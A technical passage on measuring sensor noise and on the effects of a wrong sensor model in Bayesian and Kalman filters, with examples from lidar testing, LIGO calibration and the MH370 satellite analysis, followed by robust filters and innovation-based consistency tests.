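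The engineer takes off the lens, lights the image sensor evenly, and takes a pair of images at each of many exposure levels, from darkness to near saturation. The average of the pair gives the mean grey value μ. Subtracting one image from the other cancels whatever is the same in both, such as a pixel that is always slightly too bright, and half the variance of the difference is the noise variance σ². The points should then lie on a straight line:

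σ² = σ²_dark + K·(μ − μ_dark)

The slope K is the number of grey levels per electron, and the intercept is the noise variance in darkness. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 4.1. Rounding to whole grey levels adds 1/12 to that variance, and the remaining 4.0 corresponds to a dark noise of 2 grey levels, or 4 electrons. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a mean signal of 5,000 grey levels and a standard deviation of 50, or 1%. A pixel that collects 100 electrons has a mean signal of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.4, or 11%. Because the standard deviation depends on the signal, a likelihood with a single σ for all pixels would be wrong almost everywhere in the image.

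None of this requires knowing how much light reached the sensor, as long as the light was steady between the two images. Measuring the share of photons that the sensor converts into electrons does require it, so the standard calls for a calibrated photodiode for that step. The full test measures a pixel's noise for a known amount of light and leaves out the objects, materials and lighting that determine how much light arrives.

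### Lidar against a surveyed target

To test a lidar, an engineer places a flat panel of known reflectivity at a distance measured with a surveying instrument and records perhaps a thousand ranges from one beam. The average error is the bias. The standard deviation of the ranges gives σ for the hit component of the beam mixture in the previous section, and the share of pulses that never return gives the weight of the max component.

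These numbers depend on the panel's reflectivity, distance and angle. The returning light is proportional to reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, so a panel that reflects 10% at 50 m returns as much light as one that reflects 90% at 150 m. Angle matters because the beam has width. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians makes a 15 cm spot at 50 m, and if the panel is tilted by 60°, the near and far edges of that spot differ in range by 26 cm.

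Ten distances, four reflectivities and five angles make 200 combinations. At ten readings a second, taking a thousand readings for every combination requires 5.6 hours in total, not counting the time to move the panel. Adding three temperatures and three rain intensities raises the total to 1,800 combinations and 50 hours. Every target is still flat and opaque, so the tests can't reveal errors like those Rife and Li found at the window in Oxford.

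The results have their own uncertainty, and the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international reference document, gives an agreed way to state it. The guide distinguishes two ways of evaluating uncertainty. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated readings. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or physical reasoning. The types describe how the uncertainty was evaluated, not whether the errors are random or systematic.

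Suppose the thousand readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The Type A uncertainty of their average is 20 mm/√1000, or 0.6 mm. The surveying instrument's certificate gives its accuracy as ±3 mm. With no reason to prefer any value in that interval, the guide's method treats all of them as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of 3/√3, or 1.7 mm. The combined standard uncertainty is 1.8 mm. Ten times as many readings would reduce the Type A part to 0.2 mm but the total only to 1.7 mm, so an engineer who then reported only the Type A part would understate the uncertainty by a factor of nearly nine.

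### Pushing LIGO's mirrors with light

LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors 4 km apart. No surveying instrument can measure such changes, so the staff create a known one. Each photon calibrator shines a laser on a mirror and varies its power at a chosen frequency. The reflected light pushes the mirror back and forth. *Improving the absolute accuracy of the gravitational wave detectors* (2018) gives the formula, which above 20 Hz and without a correction for rotation reduces to

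displacement = 2P·cos θ / (c·M·ω²)

Here P is the laser power, θ the angle at which the beam arrives, c the speed of light, M the mirror's mass and ω the angular frequency (2π times the frequency). For a 40 kg mirror, 1 W of power at 100 Hz and a head-on beam, the displacement is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ m, a quarter of the width of a proton.

The calculation doesn't use the interferometer's output, so the test is independent of the instrument. Its largest uncertainty comes from the laser power. In *Precise calibration of LIGO test mass actuators using photon radiation pressure* (2009), researchers measured the power with detectors calibrated by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also used two beams placed symmetrically about the mirror's centre, because a laser slightly dents the surface it pushes on. These and other improvements reduced the uncertainty in calibrating the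 mirrors' actuators to less than 2%. *The Advanced LIGO Photon Calibrators* (2016) reports that the calibrators were supplying reference displacements accurate to better than 1%.

LIGO already had a calibration based on the voice coils that move its mirrors. *Search for Gravitational Wave Bursts from Soft Gamma Repeaters* (2009), a thesis on LIGO's early data, reports that the photon calibrators revealed two discrepancies with that calibration, one in the timing of the detector's response. The main reason to use a physically different reference is that repeating a test with the same method can't expose an error in the method.

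A single calibration is not enough for a detector whose response changes over months. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) describes how the LIGO staff ran the calibrators continuously at eight frequencies during the second part of the latest observing run and compared the known motion with the motion that the detector measured. The difference at each frequency was the remaining systematic error. In earlier runs, scientists waited months for an error estimate. *Toward Low-Latency, High-Fidelity Calibration of the LIGO Detectors with Enhanced Monitoring Tools* (2025) reports that they now get one with the data that LIGO releases within moments of recording.

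Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, checked its photon calibrators against a Newtonian calibrator, which moves a mirror by the gravitational pull of rotating masses. According to *Calibration of the AdvancedVirgo+ Gravitational Wave Detector* (2026), the Newtonian calibrator has a systematic uncertainty of about 0.12%, compared with 0.48% for the photon calibrators, so Virgo's staff adjusted the photon calibrators to agree with it. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026) puts the Newtonian calibrator's uncertainty at 0.17% during commissioning. It also notes that the Newtonian calibrator served as the reference only at about 36 Hz, and the photon calibrators covered the other frequencies. Both figures are less than a tenth of the uncertainty in Virgo's final output, which is around 2.5% in amplitude.

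Few other sensors can be tested while they work. LIGO's staff can add a known signal because the detector stays in one place and they can confine the signal to a few narrow frequencies. A moving car's sensors can't be tested this way because nobody can add a known object, such as a tree, to the scene ahead.

### The satellite data from flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. After military radar lost it, the aircraft kept answering automatic messages from a satellite ground station for another six hours, mostly about an hour apart. The messages contained no position, but the ground station logged when each reply arrived and at what frequency. In *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370*, Davey, Gordon and colleagues (2016) used those logs to compute a probability distribution for the place where the flight ended.

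A reply's delay depends on the distance from the satellite to the aircraft, and its frequency depends on the aircraft's motion. To measure the noise in both, the team used logs from the same aircraft's 20 previous flights, for which its own reports gave the true positions. The timing errors were roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 29 microseconds for the most common type of message, or about 4.3 km in the distance to the satellite.

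The earlier flights also revealed an unexpected error. Some messages, typically those sent when the aircraft logged on to the network, had timing errors close to a whole multiple of 7,820 microseconds, equivalent to about 1,170 km. The team never fully explained these errors, but could correct for them by subtracting the multiple and giving those messages a wider standard deviation of 43 microseconds. Two of the messages from the lost flight, including the last one, needed this correction.

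The frequency errors were harder to model. They had a standard deviation of 4.3 Hz with outliers removed, but their average drifted during a flight, partly depending on location, and the team could not find a formula for the drift. They increased the standard deviation in their model to 7 Hz and treated the average as an unknown constant for the filter to estimate.

Davey and colleagues then ran the whole method on six flights with known routes, four of them by the same aircraft. From each flight they drew ten random sets of messages about an hour apart, to imitate the data from MH370. The true position lay inside the filter's 85% probability region in all 60 tests, compared with the 51 or so expected from a perfectly calibrated filter. They conclude that their distributions are somewhat too wide, which is safer for a search than being too narrow.

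The 60 samples are weaker evidence for that than 60 independent tests would be, because the ten from each flight share the same route, the same errors in the wind forecast and much of the same frequency error, as the team acknowledges. If each flight counts as a single test, a perfectly calibrated filter would get all six right 38% of the time. At least one of the six, the aircraft's last flight before the accident, was also among the 20 used to calculate the noise figures.

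The larger difficulty is that good sensor noise figures alone couldn't determine the aircraft's route. A timing measurement places the aircraft somewhere on a ring around the point below the satellite, and its position on the ring depends on how it flew between messages. With timing alone, the filter found two groups of routes, one to the north and one to the south. The frequency recorded during an unanswered phone call at 18:39 UTC ruled out the northern group, whose predicted frequencies were more than ten standard deviations off. After that, changing the assumed frequency noise had no significant effect on the result unless the team made it unrealistically small, below 1 Hz.

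The team's world model assumed that turns, speed changes and climbs happen at random, with an average gap of anywhere from six minutes to ten hours. A turn could be of any angle up to 180° with equal probability, and a new speed could be anything from 0.73 to 0.84 times the speed of sound. The team chose these ranges partly on expert advice and made them looser than for ordinary flying because the flight was abnormal. For the descent, they used the accident investigators' judgement that every spot within 28 km of the last position in the air was equally likely, with the probability falling beyond that. This assumption largely set the width of the search area across the final ring. Tests on scheduled flights can check the noise figures, but not assumptions about how an aircraft moves when something has gone badly wrong.

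Searchers have not found the wreck. Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 km² of seabed before stopping in January 2017, and the exploration company Ocean Infinity searched again in 2018. KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026) reports that the company covered another 7,571 km² in 28 days between March 2025 and January 2026 and found nothing. In June, ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reported that Malaysia had since extended the contract by a year. In early December, ABC Color's *Familias de desaparecidos en el vuelo MH370* (2026) reported that the search was due to resume on 6 December, with 7,428.54 km² left to cover. Gartland's *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (2026) reported that the ship was already nearing the area.

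A search that finds nothing is also a sensor reading, so Bayes' rule applies to it. If an area held 90% of the probability and the sonar would have found a wreck there 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the area's probability to 31%. We still can't tell from this which assumption was wrong. Timing noise is unlikely to explain the failed search, because even an error of three standard deviations changes the distance to the satellite by only 13 km, and a pilot could have glided much further than that after the fuel ran out. The sonar may also have passed over the wreck and missed it.

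### How many trials a rare error takes

A few thousand readings are enough to measure ordinary noise, but safety often depends on large errors that are very rare. If such an error has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 30 million trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in ten million. If one error occurs during the test, the same bound requires about 47 million trials.

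A sensor that takes ten independent readings a second completes 30 million trials in about 35 days. But readings are seldom independent. If a robot is parked facing a window, or a satellite signal is bouncing off a building, the same error may last for ten minutes. The 6,000 readings in those ten minutes then amount to about one trial, and at that rate 30 million trials take about 570 years.

A company could run 570 sensors for a year instead, if their errors are independent. A fault in the software they all share would break that assumption. Another option is to fit a curve to the measured errors and use its tail to estimate the size of rare ones. On a Gaussian, an error with a probability of one in ten million lies 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a typical dataset. Davey and colleagues had 3,392 frequency errors from flights, enough to rule out an unseen kind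 of fault only if it occurred more than about once in 1,100 readings. Even in that small sample, large negative errors were more common than the fitted Gaussian predicted. Engineers in satellite navigation replace the fitted curve with an overbound, whose tails are deliberately heavier, but the data still can't confirm the shape of the tails that far from the mean.

### Checking simulated sensors against recordings

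Carmakers make up for some of the missing test time with simulation, in which software generates the camera images and lidar scans that a car would receive. The simulated sensor is itself a sensor model and needs the same kind of validation. Engineers usually drive a route with the real sensor and an accurate positioning system, rebuild the scene in the simulator, move the simulated sensor along the same path, and compare the two sets of readings. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can submit evidence from simulation, but they must show that their simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing the results with physical tests.

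Comparing simulated and real sensor data is most useful when done on the raw readings. Some engineers instead run the car's perception software on both and check that it detects the same objects, but the result then depends on the system under test. The software might correctly detect another vehicle in both datasets even if the simulated lidar returns twice as many points from it as the real lidar.

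Averages over a whole scan can also hide important errors. A simulator that treats glass as an opaque wall would get most readings wrong at a window like the one in Oxford. But if windows fill 1% of the scan, it would still match the recording on the other 99% of the beams and get a good overall score. Engineers therefore have to compare the simulator with recordings surface by surface, using recordings that they didn't use to tune it.

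Simulation does not remove the limit on measuring rare sensor errors. A hundred hours of recordings contain 600 ten-minute periods, so if errors last that long, recordings with no faults show only that fewer than one period in 200 has a fault. A simulator can put the car through millions of traffic situations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it will produce a rare sensor fault only if someone has already seen or predicted that fault and written it into the model.

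## What a wrong sensor model does to the estimate

A likelihood can be wrong because the tests left something out, such as windows when the tests used only flat panels, or because conditions have changed since the tests. Later readings can't correct a poor likelihood the way they correct a poor prior, because the filter uses that likelihood to interpret every reading.

### Where the posterior ends up

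Suppose a robot stands still and its range finder takes n independent readings of a wall. Up to a constant, the log posterior for a distance x is the log prior plus the sum of log p(z|x) over all the readings. As n grows, the log prior becomes negligible, and the posterior concentrates on the distance with the highest average log-likelihood.

Statisticians express this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the readings really come from a distribution p₀, then

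KL(x) = average of log( p₀(z) / p(z|x) ) over readings z from p₀

The divergence is zero if the model's distribution for x is identical to p₀, and positive otherwise. Since p₀ doesn't depend on x, the distance with the highest average log-likelihood also has the smallest divergence. If the model is correct, that is the true distance. If the model is misspecified, no value of x reproduces p₀, and the posterior concentrates on the value with the smallest divergence.

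Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior may end up confined to a set of several values and never settle on one. For example, suppose the wall is 10.0 m away, the sensor's standard deviation is 5 cm, and the filter considers only two distances, 9.9 m and 10.1 m. Both are equally close to the truth, so chance determines which one the filter favors. After 100 readings, the filter has a 91% chance of being more than 99% certain of one of the two wrong distances, and later readings can switch it to the other.

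The width of the posterior can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that with many readings the posterior is approximately a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, even if the model is wrong. For a single quantity, the two variances that ought to agree are

variance of the posterior = 1 / (n·V)

real variance of the estimate = B / (n·V²)

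V is the second derivative of the KL divergence at its minimum, and B is the variance across readings of the slope of the log-likelihood at that point. If the model is correct, B equals V. For example, if the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is σ², then V is 1 and B is σ². A region that should contain the true value 95% of the time will then contain it almost always if σ is much smaller than 1, and almost never if σ is much larger.

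*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) formally defines a region as well calibrated if, in the long run, it contains the closest value with the stated probability. With a biased sensor, the closest value isn't the true distance, so even a well-calibrated region can exclude the true distance to the wall.

### Four faults

The table below shows four faults in the same filter. The filter starts with a vague prior and assumes that sensor errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm. After 100 readings it computes a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 cm, so the estimate's real error should exceed three standard deviations, or 1.5 cm, only 0.27% of the time. After 10,000 readings this three-sigma bound shrinks to 0.15 cm.

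| Fault | The sensor's real errors | Beyond the bound, 100 readings | Beyond the bound, 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variance | The standard deviation is 10 cm | 13% | 13% |
| Thin tails | One reading in 100 has a standard deviation of 1 m | 16% | 18% |
| Unmodelled bias | Every reading is 2 cm too long | 84% | practically 100% |
| Correlated errors | All readings share an error with a standard deviation of 2 cm | 47% | 94% |

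If the model's variance is too small or its tails are too thin, the average of the readings still approaches the true distance, and the posterior is too narrow by a roughly constant factor. A bias or an error shared across readings doesn't average out, so the real error levels off while the computed standard deviation keeps shrinking, and the bound fails more often as data accumulate.

### One hundred beams and one wall

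Suppose a robot locates itself on a map, and 100 of its lidar beams hit the same wall. Each beam has its own random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The wall's position on the map is also wrong, by an amount that is the same for all 100 beams but varies from wall to wall with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

The filter multiplies the 100 likelihoods as if the errors were independent. It therefore computes a variance of 5²/100 = 0.25 cm² for the robot's distance from the wall, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The real error is the map's error plus the average of the beams' errors, and their variances add:

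real variance = 2² + 5²/100 = 4.25 cm², a standard deviation of 2.06 cm

The filter's three-sigma bound of 1.5 cm is only 0.73 times the error's true standard deviation, so a Gaussian error exceeds the bound about 47% of the time. The 100 beams together give about as much information as six independent ones, and adding beams cannot bring the error's standard deviation below 2 cm.

Tests of individual beams would hardly reveal the problem. Over many walls, each beam's errors relative to the map have a standard deviation of 5.4 cm, only 8% more than the model assumes. Within a single scan, the readings scatter around their average by the expected 5 cm. Testing the lidar against a surveyed panel would also give 5 cm, because that test doesn't use the map.

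The overconfidence does further harm when the filter combines the scan with other information. If the wheel sensors predict the robot's position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the filter gives the scan a weight of 0.80, when the correct weight is 0.19. The combined estimate has a real standard deviation of 1.66 cm, so the robot would do better to ignore the lidar and rely on its wheels. (Different sensors can also share errors, which a later section covers.)

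### How a filter diverges

The damage accumulates because each posterior becomes the next prior. If the robot stays in front of the wall, the map's error is the same in every scan. At ten scans a second, a filter that assumes the robot is stationary computes a standard deviation of 0.05 cm after ten seconds, while the real error is still about 2 cm. The gain shrinks along with the computed variance, so when the robot moves, the filter hardly responds to the new readings.

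The same thing happens if the world model leaves out a motion. Suppose a parked robot creeps downhill at 1 cm per second while its world model treats it as stationary. Its range finder has a standard deviation of 20 cm and takes ten readings a second. The estimate is the average of all the readings so far, which lags behind by half the distance travelled. After 100 seconds the estimate is wrong by 50 cm, but its computed standard deviation is 0.6 cm. Engineers use the term divergence for this growing error. By then the innovations average 50 cm, so a test on them, such as those in the next section, would reveal the fault.

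Engineers usually prevent divergence by increasing Q, the variance of the disturbances. With 2.1 cm of assumed random motion between readings, the gain never falls below 0.1, and the estimate lags by only 0.9 cm. But the filter can then no longer average out much of the sensor noise, so even if the robot is stationary, the computed standard deviation stays at 6.3 cm however long it waits.

### Assuming more noise

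The simplest way to correct an overconfident likelihood is to multiply the sensor variance R by a factor c. For the 100 beams, c = 17 raises each beam's assumed standard deviation from 5 cm to 20.6 cm. The filter then computes the correct standard deviation for its estimate, 2.06 cm, and the error exceeds three standard deviations only 0.27% of the time.

That factor is correct only for 100 beams. With 400 beams, it gives 1.03 cm, about half the real figure of 2.02 cm. It also discards good information about the robot's heading. The map's error shifts the wall without turning it, so it doesn't affect the heading relative to the wall, but the filter now computes a heading uncertainty four times too large.

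Inflation guarantees that a linear filter's computed variance is never smaller than the real variance of its error, provided that the assumed variances of the sensor noise, the disturbances and the starting state are all at least as large as the real ones. This holds because both variances obey the same update equations with the same gain, and every term added to the real one is no larger than the matching term in the computed one. The guarantee also requires errors that average zero and are independent from one time step to the next. For a single scan of 100 beams, 20.6 cm is the smallest noise per beam that meets the variance condition if all beams are given the same value. Repeated scans of the same wall violate the independence condition because the map's error persists.

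A more exact remedy is to model the shared error, either by giving every pair of beams a covariance of 4 cm² or by adding the wall's offset to the state, as engineers do with a gyroscope's bias. This works for any number of beams and leaves the heading unaffected, but someone must first identify the error and estimate its size. Satellite navigation systems for aircraft instead use overbounds, which a later section explains.

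Raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 also reduces its influence. Statisticians call the resulting posterior tempered or fractional. For a Gaussian, this is the same as dividing the variance by w, so w = 1/17 gives the result above, with the same drawbacks. Unlike variance inflation, it also works for likelihoods without a single variance, such as the four-part beam mixture. Applying the same power to every reading does not change the KL-closest value, so it can correct the posterior's width but not a bias.

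The difficulty is choosing w, which statisticians also call the learning rate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several methods. For the 100 beams, any method that relied on the scatter within one scan would give a value near 1, because that scatter matches the model.

### Likelihoods with heavier tails

To deal with outliers, engineers can replace the Gaussian with a curve that falls off more slowly. Writing r for the error divided by σ, the two usual choices are:

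- Student-t: p(z|x) is proportional to (1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2). A smaller ν gives heavier tails.
- Huber: −log p(z|x) is r²/2 for errors up to a threshold k, and k·|r| − k²/2 beyond it, plus a constant.

Suppose one of 100 readings is 3 m too short because someone walked past. Under a Gaussian likelihood, that reading moves the estimate by 3 cm, six times the estimate's computed standard deviation. Under a Huber likelihood with k = 1.345, it moves the estimate by about 0.08 cm, and under a Student-t likelihood with ν = 3, by less than 0.01 cm.

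Heavier tails do little to correct for the map's error, because it shifts all 100 beams together and none of them is an outlier. With the same Student-t likelihood, the computed standard deviation rises only from 0.5 to about 0.57 cm, and errors in the estimate still exceed three standard deviations about 40% of the time.

The Huber and Student-t likelihoods behave differently when the prediction is vague. In the first section's example, the filter predicted a wall at 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and the range finder returned 4.0 m. The Huber likelihood puts the wall at 4.23 m, the same as the Gaussian, because an outlier's pull stays constant beyond the threshold and the prediction is too weak to overcome it. With a Student-t, an outlier's pull weakens as the error grows, and the most probable distance is 9.24 m.

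Neither curve gives a Gaussian posterior, so the filter has to approximate it, often with several iterations per reading. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) reduces this computation with a modified correction step, derived from the Huber function, that also handles sudden shocks to the system. *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) uses the Student-t only for the sensor channels that produce outliers and keeps the Gaussian for the rest.

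### Replacing the likelihood with another loss

Generalised Bayesian filtering replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with another loss function ℓ, a penalty for states that fit the reading badly:

posterior ∝ exp(−ℓ(x)) · prior

In *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2020), Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues used a loss that limits the effect of contaminated readings and computed the posterior with a particle filter. More recent versions of this method keep the Kalman filter's Gaussian form.

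*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) presents the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), which raises the likelihood to a power that depends on the innovation v. In one version the power is W² = 1 / (1 + v²/(c²·R)), where the engineer chooses the threshold c. Raising the likelihood to this power is the same as dividing R by W², so the filter needs no iterations. In the paper's tracking tests, WoLF ran as fast as a Kalman filter, while two iterative robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long.

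*Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (Reimann and Reich, 2026) uses a loss called diffusion score matching, which compares the slopes of log-densities. This loss slightly shifts the innovation v (the reading minus its predicted value) and multiplies the reading's precision (the inverse of its variance) by 2 / (1 + v²/(q²·S)), where S is the innovation's predicted variance and q² is a threshold. A reading that matches the prediction therefore counts up to twice as much as in a Kalman filter.

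*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) presents KF-PrO, a filter that chooses the posterior by how well it predicts the reading. Its loss averages the likelihood over the posterior, then takes the negative logarithm. Standard Bayesian updating averages the log-likelihood instead, which favours a narrow posterior even if the readings scatter more than any single state would explain. KF-PrO has no thresholds to set.

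The table shows the four filters applied to the wall example, with an ordinary reading of 9.4 m and the outlier of 4.0 m. The WoLF threshold c is 3, and q² is 1, the default for a single sensor.

| Filter | Estimate after a reading of 9.4 m | Estimate after a reading of 4.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 9.42 ± 0.20 m | 4.23 ± 0.20 m |
| WoLF | 9.44 ± 0.27 m | 8.81 ± 0.90 m |
| Score matching | 9.38 ± 0.16 m | 6.49 ± 0.65 m |
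| KF-PrO | 9.52 ± 0.46 m | 9.00 ± 2.23 m |

The outlier more than doubles KF-PrO's standard deviation, so a second reading near 4 m would move the estimate much further. However, an ordinary reading also leaves KF-PrO more than twice as uncertain as the Kalman filter. Score matching instead makes the estimate too certain. Reimann and Reich calculate that, with a correct model and a single sensor, each reading adds on average 31% more precision than it should.

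Duran-Martin and colleagues and Reimann and Reich both prove that one reading, however extreme, can change their filters' posteriors only by a limited amount, which isn't true of the Kalman filter. Reimann and Reich's proof allows any true error distribution. They also prove that the average computed variance stays bounded if the readings keep determining the state and the innovations have a bounded mean square. These proofs cover linear filters, or linear approximations in the case of Duran-Martin and colleagues' WoLF, and they don't establish that a 90% region contains the truth 90% of the time. WoLF also assumes that the sensor's ordinary noise variance is known and that the state makes no unexpected jumps.

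Shen and colleagues prove that in a single step, KF-PrO moves the estimate no further than the Kalman filter does, and that for a single quantity its variance is at least as large. They say its longer-term theoretical properties are not well understood.

### Results on simulated data

Reimann and Reich measured how often 90% regions contained the true value in two simulations, one of a target moving across a plane (2,500 runs) and one using Lorenz-96, a simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere (500 runs). They added extra noise to up to a quarter of the readings, with a standard deviation between 2.5 and 27.5 times the assumed one. For Lorenz-96, the baseline was an ensemble Kalman filter, which represents the belief with a small set of sample states, and the robust filters were variants of it. The table gives the median over all noise settings, with the range in brackets.

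| Filter | Tracking, correct model | Tracking, all settings | Lorenz-96, correct model | Lorenz-96, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 64% (27–90%) | 92% | 12% (6–92%) |
| WoLF | 92% | 92% (90–92%) | 98% | 98% (97–98%) |
| Score matching | 86% | 86% (84–86%) | 92% | 91% (90–92%) |

The standard filter lost track of the simulated atmosphere when the data were contaminated. WoLF's uncertainty regions were too wide in that test, and score matching's were slightly too narrow in the tracking test. Score matching was a little more accurate than WoLF throughout, though Reimann and Reich think a different power for WoLF would probably close part of the gap.

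Shen and colleagues compared their filter, KF-PrO, with the Kalman filter, two versions of WoLF and two other robust filters. In a tracking test with heavy-tailed sensor noise, a version of WoLF had the smallest position error. KF-PrO did better when the target moved in ways that the world model did not include, but it ran 10 to 20 times slower than the Kalman filter.

They also simulated a 60-variable Lorenz-96 model whose driving force switched between two settings, but the filters' model didn't include the switch. Two filters that reject outliers did worse than one with no protection against them. Once the estimate was wrong, correct readings were far from the prediction, so the filters kept rejecting them. Rejecting surprising readings is therefore risky unless the prediction is reliable.

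Both papers used sensor errors that were independent from one time step to the next, so their results don't show how the filters would perform with a lasting error like the map's.

### Estimating the noise while the filter runs

An adaptive filter estimates R from its own innovations. Since the innovation's expected variance is h²·P⁻ + R, the filter can average v² over the last N readings and subtract the part due to the prediction:

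estimated R = average of v² − h²·P⁻

If the robot passes many walls and applies this formula to each beam separately, it gets a standard deviation of 5.4 cm per beam. The computed standard deviation for the scan rises to 0.54 cm, and errors exceed three computed standard deviations 43% of the time instead of 47%. If the filter treats the average of the 100 beams as one reading, the formula gives the correct standard deviation of 2.06 cm.

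The formula depends on P⁻ being right. If the world model understates the disturbances, the formula counts the extra error as sensor noise, and the filter gives the readings less weight when it should give them more. With 50 independent readings, the estimated innovation variance is uncertain by about 20%. A longer window reduces this uncertainty but takes longer to register a change.

A single outlier that is 3 m off raises the noise estimate for a 5 cm sensor to 43 cm until the outlier leaves the 50-reading window. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) addresses cases where outliers and changing noise occur together. It combines a Student-t filter with online noise estimates and switches between them according to a probability.

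Adaptive estimation also fails if the robot stays in front of one wall. The position estimate shifts within a few scans to compensate for the map's error, and after that the innovations contain only the 5 cm of beam noise.

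## Checking a running filter for a wrong sensor model

A running filter has no access to the true state, but it predicts each sensor reading before it arrives, so its model can be checked against the readings. If the model is correct, the innovations (the differences between actual and predicted readings) average zero, have the variance S that the filter computes for them, and are uncorrelated over time. Engineers test all three properties, usually following Yaakov Bar-Shalom's textbooks on target tracking.

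### The size of the innovations

The normalized innovation squared (NIS) of a single-number reading is v²/S, where v is the innovation and S is its predicted variance. For a reading with several numbers, it is vᵀS⁻¹v, where v is the vector of innovations and S is their predicted covariance matrix. In the wall example, where S was 1.04, the ordinary reading of 9.4 m has an NIS of 0.35, and the outlier of 4.0 m has an NIS of 34.6.

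If the model is correct, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. It has one degree of freedom for each number in the reading, and its mean equals that number. For the range finder, the probability of a value above 34.6 is about 4 in a billion.

A single ordinary NIS value is weak evidence about the filter, so engineers add up the NIS over many steps. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) states that the sum over K steps, with m numbers per reading, has K·m degrees of freedom. For a two-dimensional position fix and 50 steps, the sum has 100 degrees of freedom, and a correct filter gives a sum between 74 and 130 in 95% of runs. The table shows how often the sum falls outside that range if the innovations are larger or smaller than the filter predicts.

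| Real standard deviation | Average sum | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller | 64 | 87% |
| As modelled | 100 | 5% |
| 10% larger | 121 | 30% |
| 25% larger | 156 | 89% |
| 50% larger | 225 | practically 100% |

The test is good at finding large errors but poor at finding small ones. Catching the 10% error nine times out of ten would take about 290 steps. The test also flags a correct filter in one window out of 20, which at ten readings a second means 36 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real errors.

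A flag also doesn't identify the cause. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average NIS by the number of dimensions, so a correct filter scores about 1. A higher score means that the computed uncertainty is too small or the estimates are biased, and a lower score means that the computed uncertainty is too large. Since S combines the sensor's variance with the prediction's, a high score can come from a bad sensor model or a bad world model.

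### The sign and timing of the innovations

Squaring the innovations discards their sign, which is often more informative than their size. For example, the parked robot from the previous section creeps downhill at 1 cm per second while its world model treats it as stationary. After 20 seconds and 200 readings, its average NIS is about 1.08, well inside the range of 0.81 to 1.21 for a correct filter. But the innovations average 5 cm in one direction, and that average should have a standard deviation of only 1.4 cm, so a test of the mean catches a fault that the NIS test usually misses.

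The whiteness test checks whether successive innovations are related. For N innovations, the correlation at a lag of one step is approximately

ρ = Σ vₖ·vₖ₊₁ / Σ vₖ²

With a correct model, the correlation ρ between successive innovations is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N for N innovations. Suppose a range finder's errors have the modelled standard deviation of 20 cm, but each error carries over half of the previous one. The normalized innovation squared (NIS) still averages about 1, but ρ is about 0.5. For 100 innovations, a correct filter would keep ρ within ±0.2 in 95% of runs.

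The whiteness test also helps when two mistakes cancel in the NIS. If an engineer sets the sensor variance R too high and the disturbance variance Q too low, S can still be correct and the NIS looks normal. But the gain is then too small, so the estimate lags behind the state and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. If the gain is too large, they tend to alternate in sign.

### Comparing the estimate with the truth

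The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) applies the same idea to the state. For a single quantity it is (x − m)²/P, the squared error of the estimate divided by the variance the filter computes for it. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that NEES requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or with an external reference system.

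*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the usual procedure of averaging the NEES over many simulated runs and applying a two-sided chi-squared test. With four state variables and 50 runs, the summed NEES has 200 degrees of freedom, and the average should lie between 3.3 and 4.8 in 95% of experiments.

The NEES can reveal faults that innovations cannot. For the robot that aims 100 beams at a misplaced wall, the real variance after one scan is 4.25 cm², but the computed variance is 0.25 cm². The NEES therefore averages 17 over many such walls, when it should average 1. After ten seconds in front of the same wall, it averages about 1,600, although the NIS of the later scans is normal.

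A simulated NEES test cannot detect a wrong sensor model if the simulator generates readings from the same likelihood that the filter uses, because the test never involves the real sensor. It can still find programming mistakes and bad approximations.

### What innovations cannot reveal

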